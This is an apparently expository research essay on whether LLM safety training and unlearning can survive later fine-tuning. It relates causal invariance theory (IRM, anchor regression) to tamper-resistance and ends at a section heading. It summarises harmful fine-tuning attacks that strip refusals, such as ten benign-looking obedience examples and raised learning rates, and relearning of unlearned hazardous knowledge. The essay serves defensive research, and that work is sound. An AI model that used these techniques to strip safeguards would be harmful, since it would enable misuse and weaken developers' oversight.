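# Can safety properties be made invariant to unknown future fine-tuning?

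## Fine-tuning, safety properties and the guarantee in question

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by first training the network to predict text from a very large corpus, then training it further to follow instructions. During the later stage they also work on safety. They may teach the model to refuse requests for help with a crime, or try to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A *safety property* is any measurable behaviour of this sort that the developer wants to keep.

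Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, is the usual way to adapt a general model to a particular job. It is done by people other than the original developer, and it can weaken the safety properties the developer trained in. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than twenty cents. Harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. Several lines of research now try to make safety properties outlast fine-tuning. One borrows an idea from causal statistics and trains the model so that the property stays the same across a few known training situations, in the hope that it will also stay the same in unforeseen ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient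 Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. To judge whether that hope is justified, we need to state precisely what should stay the same, and under which fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the released model. The person who fine-tunes it supplies prompts $x_i$ together with the answers $y_i$ they want, and an optimizer searches for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes those answers likely:

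$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

The optimizer searches in small steps. At each step, it uses a handful of examples to calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the sum, then moves the weight a little in that direction. The *learning rate* sets how far. Refusals are not part of the formula unless someone includes them in the dataset, so the old behaviour survives only if the steps that fit the new data happen not to change it.

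Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but most people use methods that need fewer resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 16, then $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

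LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning but comes closer to matching it as the rank rises. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns just as well on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of this stage of training, and falls behind only when the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. Ten harmful examples are far below that limit, so the limit is unlikely to give a defender much protection.

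### Refusal training and unlearning

The simplest way to teach refusal is to add harmful prompts paired with polite refusals to a larger fine-tuning set of normal instructions and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers also train on written reasoning that justifies each refusal, or on comparisons between better and worse answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared these three approaches on three open models. None of them spread refusal across many components of the network while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

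A model that refuses to answer still contains the relevant knowledge. *Unlearning* aims to remove it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as though the developer had trained it from scratch without the unwanted data. Since retraining takes too much compute, practical methods fine-tune the finished model on the sum of a *forget* loss on the unwanted material and a *retain* loss on material whose knowledge should stay. The obvious forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, but it has no lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues found that minimizing it soon makes the model produce gibberish.

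Two methods recur in the experiments on durability. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each unwanted text as the rejected answer in a comparison with no preferred answer, and lowers its probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. This pressure weakens once the model is unlikely to produce the text, which makes training far more stable than with the reversed loss. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the network's internal activations. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes training that moves the activations on unwanted text, at one chosen layer, toward a fixed random vector. A second loss term keeps the activations on other text close to those of the frozen original.

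Researchers mostly measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). It has 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would spread it. A high score therefore does not prove that a model could help build a weapon, though a low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge needed to do so.

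Wang and colleagues define *forget quality* as one minus accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Zhang and colleagues use the same term for closeness to a retrained model, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. Each question has four options, so *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) takes 25% accuracy, the rate of random guessing, as the target. A model that meets this target has a forget quality of 0.75, not 1. A model that scored reliably higher would be avoiding the right answers, which would require some information about them.

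The bottom of the scale is also above zero. Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in much of this literature, answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning, a forget quality of 0.345. A forerunner of RMU lowered its accuracy to 29.3%, a forget quality of 0.707, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. For this model, the full range from no unlearning to chance-level accuracy is about 0.4, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.50 after fine-tuning undoes more than half of what unlearning achieved.

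### Who fine-tunes, and who is in control

*Benign fine-tuning* uses harmless data, and the person doing it does not intend to weaken safety. Typical test cases are solving school mathematics problems and sorting news articles by topic. The user may have little control over the procedure. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, customers could change only the number of passes through the data. A provider that runs the training can also inspect the data and the finished model. Microsoft, for example, checks customers' training data for harmful content, fails the job if it finds too much, and evaluates the model before the customer can deploy it.

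That arrangement is becoming less representative, at least at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Someone who wants to adapt a model can instead download an *open-weight* one, whose weights anyone can copy and change. The developer then sees neither the fine-tuning data nor the resulting model, even when the purpose is innocent.

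*Relearning* is the return of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning on related data. A virologist who trains a model on journal articles may accidentally restore what the developer removed, and an attacker may do so deliberately, starting with a few of the documents the model was made to forget. Researchers use the attacker's approach as a stress test, measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Here too, whoever runs the training has control, but screening the data helps less because a filter strict enough to block the attacker's biology papers would also block the virologist's.

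*Harmful fine-tuning* is training a model on harmful examples to remove a safety property. It can happen through a provider's service, as in the twenty-cent attack, but an attacker who holds the weights is harder to defend against. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) lists what such an attacker chooses: the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) adds that the attacker may also alter the weights before training begins. The developer acts once, before release, and the attacker can then study the defended model before attacking it. However, the attacker needs a model that is still competent as well as willing to comply with harmful requests, so a training run that makes it compliant but incoherent fails.

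### The guarantee, with its quantifiers

Let $S$ be a safety score, such as the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, or its forget quality. Let $\theta^{*}$ be the weights the developer releases. A fine-tuning procedure consists of a dataset $D$, an optimizer $A$ with all its settings, and a number of steps $T$. The guarantee in question has the form

$$\text{for every } (D, A, T) \text{ in a class } \mathcal{C}:\qquad S\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta^{*};\, D, A, T)\big)\ \ge\ s_{\min},$$

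where $\mathrm{FT}$ returns the weights at the end of training and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score the developer will accept. The order matters. One set of weights, fixed in advance, has to withstand every procedure in the class. It is much easier to show that for each procedure some defended model exists that withstands it, and much less useful, because the developer does not get to choose again after seeing the attack.

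The guarantee therefore depends on which procedures $\mathcal{C}$ contains, and it cannot contain all of them. If it did, it would include a procedure that uses as much data and as many steps as the developer used to build the model, but no safety data. Training of that length can overwrite the released weights entirely, so the attacker would get the same outcome as from random initial weights, whatever the developer did to $\theta^{*}$. A guarantee over all procedures would thus amount to a claim that nobody can ever train an unsafe network of that architecture. On a smaller scale, Qi and colleagues note that networks of this size can fit almost any data, even randomly labelled data, and this includes a list of harmful requests with compliant answers.

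Every serious version of the guarantee limits the attacker's resources. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) assumes a training budget too small to build a language model from scratch, and relies on controls on computing power to stop attackers with larger budgets. In practice the limit is probably lower, because once an attacker can download another capable model without the safety property, making the first model harder to break than the other is to obtain adds no protection.

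### Weaker guarantees worth having

One option is to bound the weight change instead of the fine-tuning procedure, and require the score to stay above the threshold for every $\Delta\theta$ of length at most $\rho$. The guarantee then covers any dataset and optimizer, provided the weights stay within that distance. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and gradients no longer than $G$, $T$ steps move the weights by at most $\eta G T$, so the property survives at least $\rho/(\eta G)$ steps. The weakness is that an attacker can cut the guaranteed number of steps to a tenth by raising the learning rate tenfold. Li, Wang and colleagues use this increase, from 0.0001 to 0.001, as one of their simple departures from the attack a defender had prepared for.

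Distance in weight space is also an unreliable measure. In an attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another, the attacker can multiply one weight matrix by a constant and divide the matrix paired with it by the same constant. This changes how the layer responds to training without changing its output. Such a change is called a *reparameterization* and takes almost no computation.

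A second option is to accept that a determined attacker will succeed and measure how long it takes. *Recovery time* is the number of training steps a stated procedure needs to bring back the unwanted behaviour. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's dataset falls to a chosen level, given fixed choices of trainable weights, optimizer, step-size rule and method for sampling training examples. If the attacker can choose from a family of procedures, the relevant recovery time is that of the fastest, and a proved lower bound on it for the whole family is a certificate.

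Recovery time is an appealing measure because it converts roughly into money, but it offers useful protection only when it is long. Zloczower and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can afford a hundred iterations but not a thousand.

A developer who worries mainly about accidents can restrict $\mathcal{C}$ to benign tasks. Much of the interest in invariance concerns this form of the guarantee, but it is hard to define which tasks count as benign. Wang and colleagues compare *task vectors*, the changes in weights that two training jobs produce, and call a dataset unrelated to the forgotten material when the two changes are nearly perpendicular. This test is clear, but a developer can apply it to a future user's dataset only after someone has trained on that dataset. A guarantee for small weight changes is not enough either,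 since a well-meaning user who trains for a long time may move the weights much further than $\rho$.

The last category is the empirical record, a list of the attacks researchers have tried and the score after each. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) is a typical example. It tests a defence called BECON by fine-tuning only on harmful instructions, over a range of training lengths and learning rates, and reports that the defence slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Such a record can never establish a universal claim, though a single successful attack can refute one. Its value depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence and how much their attacks differed from those it was trained against.

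### Four conditions, and the trouble with the fourth

A model that can no longer do anything would keep its safety score, so a stable score is not enough. Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for calling a model *immunized* against harmful fine-tuning.

Resistance can be strong or weak. Let $f$ measure how harmful the model's output is and let $\phi$ be the highest level the defender will tolerate. Under strong resistance, $f$ stays at or below $\phi$ at every step of the attack, however long it runs. To achieve this, the paper suggests cryptographic schemes that prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. Under weak resistance, $f$ only has to stay below $\phi$ for as many steps as possible, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. This number of steps is the same quantity as recovery time. The paper's preferred threshold is the harmfulness of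 the original safety-trained model before any attack. The paper does not count a model as defended merely because it ends up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack.

Stability means the immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original. It should also be no easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts.

The generalization condition requires a defence to work even though the defender will not have the attacker's data. In the easier version, the defender and attacker use different samples from the same domain, such as toxic text. In the harder version, the domains differ, as when a defence built on toxic text is tested against an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. An intermediate test leaves one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the data used to build the defence and then attacks with that category. Generalization is the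 condition closest to the "unknown" in unknown future fine-tuning, but it covers only unknown data. Unknown optimizers and learning rates fall under the resistance condition, for which the paper recommends testing learning rates from those too low to learn anything up to those high enough to wreck the model.

Finally, trainability requires that the immunized model, when fine-tuned on a harmless dataset, reach about the same performance as the original in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues mark this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They include it because adaptability is much of what makes an open-weight model valuable. If a defence takes that away, people with no bad intentions will want to undo the defence, and they would presumably share their method, which attackers could read.

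Trainability rules out a blanket guarantee, even one with a sensible cap on the attacker's budget. The optimizer receives only text and a loss, with no record of why anyone chose the text. If the class $\mathcal{C}$ includes every dataset up to a certain size, then resistance means that none of them pushes the safety score below the threshold, while trainability means that the model learns the harmless ones at normal speed. A model can't meet both requirements if learning a harmless-looking dataset means losing the safety property. Qi and colleagues built such a dataset from ten examples, none with explicitly toxic content, that trained the model to put obedience to the user first. After fine-tuning on them, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 complied with almost any harmful instruction. A model could resist this dataset only by failing to learn something that, on its face, a legitimate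 customer might want to teach.

The same difficulty arises with knowledge. When Li, Pan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology, the model's score on ordinary virology questions also dropped sharply. Most people would consider it harmless to fine-tune that model on virology again, but doing so may also restore some of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Slowing all training equally does not help, because it reduces trainability by the same factor as it lengthens recovery time. The BECON paper reports a clear trade-off between stronger resistance and overall performance, which suggests that real defences have some of this drawback.

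Rosati and colleagues ask for a model that stays trainable on harmless data but resists training on harmful data, and these goals conflict only partly. A model could in principle satisfy both where learning from one kind of data moves the weights in directions that barely affect performance on the other. Guaranteeing this requires a class of fine-tuning tasks that excludes those where the two overlap, and some reason to believe that what holds for the few tasks the developer trained on holds for the rest of the class. Causal statistics has theorems about when such a generalization is justified.

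## What causal theory proves about invariance

Causal statistics treats a system as a set of separate mechanisms. A *structural causal model* lists the variables and gives each one an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus random noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others alone. For example, a drought changes how often roads are wet, but not how much a wet road lengthens braking distance, so a formula that predicts braking distance from road wetness still works during the drought. A formula based on umbrella sales would fail if a shop cut its umbrella prices, because sales would rise without the roads getting wetter.

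### Finding causes by looking for what stays fixed

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, ran this reasoning backwards. They look for relations that stay fixed when conditions change, and infer from them which variables are causes. The data come from several *environments*, groups of observations gathered under different conditions. Let $Y$ be the variable to predict and $X$ the list of candidate predictors. The central assumption is that one vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$ works in every environment $e$:

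$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors whose coefficients are not zero. The distribution of $X^e$ may change in any way at all. In a linear model without feedback loops or hidden variables, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. The statistician needn't know which of the other variables changed.

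The method tests every subset of predictors and keeps those for which the same regression, with the same noise, fits all the environments. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset it kept. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the returned set contains only true causes with probability at least 95%. In simulations, the method stayed within this error rate, while each competing method's error rate reached 40% or more in some scenarios.

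It achieves this partly by reporting few causes. With only one environment, the empty set passes the test and the method reports no causes. Extra environments can only lengthen the list, and Peters and colleagues prove that it is complete if, for example, an experimenter fixes each predictor in turn at a value other than its usual mean. If the values equal the means, the list may be incomplete. Suppose $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \text{noise}$, with equal noise in $X_2$ and $X_3$. Holding $X_2$ at zero, and then $X_3$ at zero, gives two new environments in which $Y$ is distributed exactly as before, so the method still reports neither cause, even though the experimenter has intervened on both.

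### One stable weight among several unstable ones

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three variables. $X_1$ has variance $s$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The environments differ only in $s$.

Least squares weights each predictor by its precision as a measurement of $Y$, where $X_1$ has error variance $s$ and $X_2$ has error variance 1. The weights are $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$. As $s$ grows, the cause $X_1$ becomes a less accurate predictor than the effect $X_2$, and its weight falls toward zero.

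| Predictors used | Weights at $s=1$ | Weights at $s=10$ | Mean squared error at $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ gives the same coefficients in both environments, but its error at $s=10$ is about eleven times that of the regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 0.15 on $X_1$ and 0.85 on $X_2$, so ordinary training relies mostly on the effect, $X_2$. This works until someone interferes with $X_2$. If they hold it at 100 with $s=10$, the pooled rule's error rises to about 7,200, while the error of the rule that uses $X_1$ alone stays at 10.

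The method of Peters and colleagues can't find that rule here, because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment, and this noise changes with $s$. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing any intervention that leaves the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the variance of its noise within a finite range. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error across all such environments uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

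### Invariant risk minimization

An image or a sentence doesn't arrive as a list of candidate causes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, together with a predictor $w$ that acts on those features. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

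This problem has two levels. On the inner level, $w$ must be the best possible predictor on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. On the outer level, the method picks the pair $(\Phi, w)$ with the lowest total loss among the pairs that meet this condition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, with squared error or the usual classification loss, the inner condition means that the average of $Y$ given the features must be the same in any two environments, for every feature value that occurs in both.

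Solving the inner problem afresh for every candidate $\Phi$ takes too much computation. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalizes any environment in which changing that number would help:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The regression shows what the penalty does. For the pooled rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $+1.17$ at $s=1$ and $-1.17$ at $s=10$, so one environment would prefer smaller predictions and the other larger ones. In pooled training these slopes cancel. IRMv1 squares each before adding them, which leaves a penalty of about 2.7. For a general linear rule $aX_1+bX_2$ the slope is

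$$2\big[s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big].$$

The IRMv1 penalty can be zero at two different values of $s$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The rule with $a=0$ predicts nothing, while $a=1$ gives the causal rule, which has the smaller loss. The IRMv1 solution approaches the causal rule as $\lambda$ grows. A small $\lambda$ is not enough, because below about 3.4 even the pooled rule has a lower combined score than the causal rule.

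Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across training environments extends to all environments if several conditions hold, and these are hard to meet. There must be hidden variables $Z_1$ with $Y = Z_1\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$ in every environment. The observed input must be a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, and some linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from it. The representation must also be linear. The number of training environments needed grows with the dimension of the input, and they must differ enough that each rules out some candidate solutions. Random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments because they have the same distribution.

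If all this holds, a representation that passes the IRM test in the training environments passes it in every environment the model allows. The theorem requires linearity, but not Gaussian data, a known causal graph, or particular kinds of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they tried and failed to state a similar condition for nonlinear representations. Part of the difficulty, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, is that most guarantees in this field assume someone has measured the relevant variables, and recovering them from a nonlinear mixture is much harder. A language model is a nonlinear function of text, so the theorem doesn't cover it even before fine-tuning.

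### Guarantees up to a stated size

Protection against every possible intervention on $X_2$ raised the error at $s=10$ from 0.91 to 10. Few people would pay that to guard against changes they think unlikely. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise in which the statistician chooses how large a change to prepare for. The method needs an *anchor* $A$, a variable from outside the system that records where the differences in the data come from, such as the laboratory or the year. It chooses coefficients $b$ to minimize

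$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b)\big)^2\big],$$

where $P_A$ picks out the part of the prediction error that a linear function of $A$ can explain, and $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ the remainder. At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares. Larger values penalize errors that vary with the anchor.

In a linear model, this objective is exactly equal to the worst mean squared error over a set of *shifts*, interventions that add a vector $v$ to the variables and let the change spread through the system. The set contains every $v$ with

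$$vv^{\top}\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}.$$

Here $M$ records how strongly the anchor affects each variable, and $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The guarantee covers shifts in the directions the anchor moved the system during training, up to a size that grows with $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and a hidden variable $H$. They set $X = A + H + \text{noise}$ and $Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$, with all variances equal to 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but minimizing the objective gives $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=5$, the guarantee covers shifts in $X$ of up to $\sqrt5$ (about 2.24). Working out the errors gives the following.

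| Rule | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 2.24 | Error, shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 12.2 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule performs worst of the three when nothing shifts and best when the shift is very large. Anchor regression performs best at the shift size it was designed for, and it outperforms the causal rule until the shift reaches about 3.5. The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. If the shift acts on the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$, the causal coefficient no longer protects against it, and in a second example with such shifts, least squares outperforms the causal coefficient at every size tested.

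*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, drops the causal model. It assumes only that the variables in two training environments have finite variances, and derives an exact worst-case error for linear predictors. This result covers any new environment whose matrix of average squares and products stays within a bound set by the average of the two training environments plus $\gamma$ times a measure of their difference.

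Applied to the worked regression, with $s=1$ and $s=10$ as the training environments, this method learns the opposite rule from IRM. As $\gamma$ grows, its weights approach 0 on $X_1$ and 1 on $X_2$, because only $s$ varied in training and predicting $Y$ by copying $X_2$ has an error of exactly 1 for every $s$. The guarantee covers noise levels up to $5.5+4.5\gamma$, but it doesn't cover the environment where someone holds $X_2$ at 100, however large $\gamma$ is. From the same two environments, IRM learns a rule that keeps the coefficient fixed, while this method learns one that keeps the error fixed. Choosing between these two kinds of invariance requires an assumption about what will change next.

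### From new data to new weights

To apply these results to a safety property, let $X$ be a prompt and $Y$ the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. Every theorem above assumes that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays fixed or changes only in restricted ways. Harmful fine-tuning changes that mechanism by pairing dangerous requests with compliant answers where the developer's data had refusals. Arjovsky and colleagues note that prediction becomes impossible if such changes are arbitrary. Peters and colleagues allow interventions on $Y$ in a small number of environments and can still discover its causes, but this doesn't make the old rule correct in those environments. Anchor regression can cover added shifts in $Y$ if the anchor produced such shifts in training, but reversing the answer to every dangerous request is a different kind of change.

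A benign fine-tuning set, such as school mathematics problems, doesn't contradict the refusal rule because it contains no requests for help with a crime. But it also shares no inputs with the safety test. The IRM condition compares averages only at feature values that occur in both environments, so a representation that separates the two kinds of prompt can satisfy the condition regardless of how the model responds to dangerous requests.

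In the theorems, the environments are also versions of one system with one target. Solving mathematics problems and sorting news articles are different tasks, and no shared mechanism produces both sets of answers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat a fine-tuning dataset as an environment and apply the IRMv1 penalty to the loss on that dataset, which does not measure safety. This may still help in their experiments, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to.

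Invariance can survive an opponent who studies the prediction rule before acting, as long as the opponent changes neither the rule nor the mechanism that generates the outcome $Y$. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyse an opponent who sees the rule and then intervenes on its inputs. Their example is a driver who learns how an insurer sets its prices. The driver can fit safety features, which lower both the quoted risk and the real one, or choose a different colour of car, which may lower only the quote. Changing the colour doesn't affect the quote if the insurer's rule uses only the direct causes of accidents. For two common types of opponent, they prove that the insurer does at least as well by adding certain other variables, such as effects of $Y$ that the opponent can't manipulate. These guarantees don't cover fine-tuning, because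 it changes the prediction rule itself.

The main mismatch is that the theorems bound the loss $R^e$ of a fixed predictor as the data change from one environment to another, while a developer wants a guarantee about the results of a fixed safety test as the weights change. The difference matters even in the three-variable regression. Suppose a developer starts from the causal rule, with weights of 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$, and continues training both weights on data with $s=10$, an environment that satisfies every condition in the definition of IRM. The slope of the loss is 0 for the weight on $X_1$ and $-20$ for the weight on $X_2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises the second weight from 0 to 0.2, and training goes on until the weights reach 0.09 and 0.91. Ordinary training on permitted data thus removes the rule's invariance, because relying on $X_2$ reduces the loss.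 If someone then holds $X_2$ at 100, the error is about 8,300, compared with 10 before fine-tuning.

The theory does carry over to fine-tuning in one case. Suppose the user freezes $\Phi$, which here passes on only $X_1$, and trains only the predictor $w$ on top of it. By the definition of IRM, $w$ is already optimal in every environment the theorem covers, so on average the gradient is zero and $w$ doesn't change. This holds only for further training on the same prediction task, since a new task would need a new $w$. The developer of an open-weight model also can't stop users from applying LoRA or full fine-tuning, both of which alter the layers that compute $\Phi$.

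*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about models built from modules with separate parameters, one for each causal mechanism. When such a model is trained further on changed data, the expected gradient on a module is zero if the module had already been learned correctly, has the right causes as inputs, and represents a mechanism that hasn't changed. In the paper's example, a variable $A$ causes a variable $B$, and each has ten possible values. If only the distribution of $A$ changes, the correct model has to relearn 9 numbers, while a model with the causal direction reversed has to relearn 99. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model adapted faster, with most of the difference in the first 10 to 20 examples.

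Bengio and colleagues wanted models that learn quickly, but for a developer the useful part of their result is that some parameters don't move. If refusal were a separate, fully trained module, fine-tuning on mathematics would on average leave it unchanged. But language models use the same weight matrices to process every prompt, so a step that improves the mathematics can also change the response to a dangerous request. Modularity wouldn't help against an attacker either. Harmful fine-tuning changes the refusal mechanism, so the gradient would mainly update the refusal module. By the same counting argument, a small module takes few examples to relearn, so modularity could make refusals easier to remove deliberately.

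Extending the theorems to fine-tuning would therefore take assumptions about weight changes to replace the ones about data. Anchor regression suggests what they might look like. Let $L$ be a safety loss that rises as the model becomes less safe, and let $g$ be its gradient at the released weights. Suppose the developer carries out $k$ practice fine-tuning runs from those weights, which change them by $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$. If a future change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta\Delta^{\top}\preceq\gamma\Sigma$, then

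$$(g^{\top}\Delta)^2\ \le\ \gamma\,g^{\top}\Sigma g\ =\ \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(g^{\top}\Delta_i)^2.$$

The left side is the square of the first-order change in the safety loss. The right side depends only on the practice runs, so the developer can measure it and train to make it small.

This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the loss must be close enough to linear over the distance the weights travel, or the developer must have a bound on its curvature to add to the inequality. Second, the future weight change must be a combination of the practice changes. For a model with seven billion weights and ten practice runs, the inequality covers at most ten directions out of seven billion. The guarantee doesn't apply to a new task that moves the weights even slightly outside the span of those directions, however large $\gamma$ is. Real fine-tuning runs may mostly share a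 few directions, in which case a short list of practice tasks could cover much of the change. Whether they do is an empirical question about neural networks that the causal theorems don't address.

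## Where invariant risk minimization fails

The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues doesn't cover cases with too few training environments or a nonlinear network. Rosenfeld and colleagues resolved both cases for a simple classification model, with mostly bad results for IRM.

### How many environments a linear problem needs

In their model, a label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and it sets the average of two groups of hidden features:

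$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The *invariant* features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The $d_e$ *environmental* features $z_e$ have a mean and variance that change between environments. The learner sees a mixture $x=f(z_c,z_e)$ that in principle lets it recover both groups. It gets unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, so small samples can't explain any failure.

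When $f$ is linear, IRM's success depends on whether $E$ exceeds $d_e$. If it does, then barring coincidences, every useful linear representation that meets the IRM condition ignores $z_e$, and IRM finds the best predictor based on $z_c$. If $E$ is at most $d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation that uses $z_e$ also meets the condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor. IRM minimizes training loss among the representations that meet its condition, so it relies on $z_e$.

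This can happen with just one invariant feature, with mean $y$, and two environmental features, where all three have variance 1 and both labels are equally common. The environmental features have means $2y$ and $y$ in the first environment, and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Each environmental feature alone relates differently to the label in the two environments, but their sum has mean $3y$ in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, which meets the IRM condition. The last column below gives the accuracy in a new environment where the environmental features have means $-2y$ and $-y$.

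| Features the rule uses | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of environmental features only | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both (the IRM solution) | 99.0% | 6.8% |

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same rule as IRM here, because the problem is symmetric in the two environmental features. Adding a third training environment with means $y$ and $-y$ would fix IRM, because the sum of the two features would have mean zero there. Adding one with means $3y$ and $0$ would not help, because the sum would still have mean $3y$. The theorem excludes such coincidences.

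In general, a representation that meets the IRM condition can still use $d_e+1-E$ dimensions of environmental features, so each extra environment removes one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $d_e$ to be far larger than $E$ for complex data such as images. They also show that with too few environments, there is often a predictor that uses only environmental features, meets the IRM condition and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, as in the second row of the table. The same results hold for several proposed alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

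### A nonlinear predictor that looks invariant

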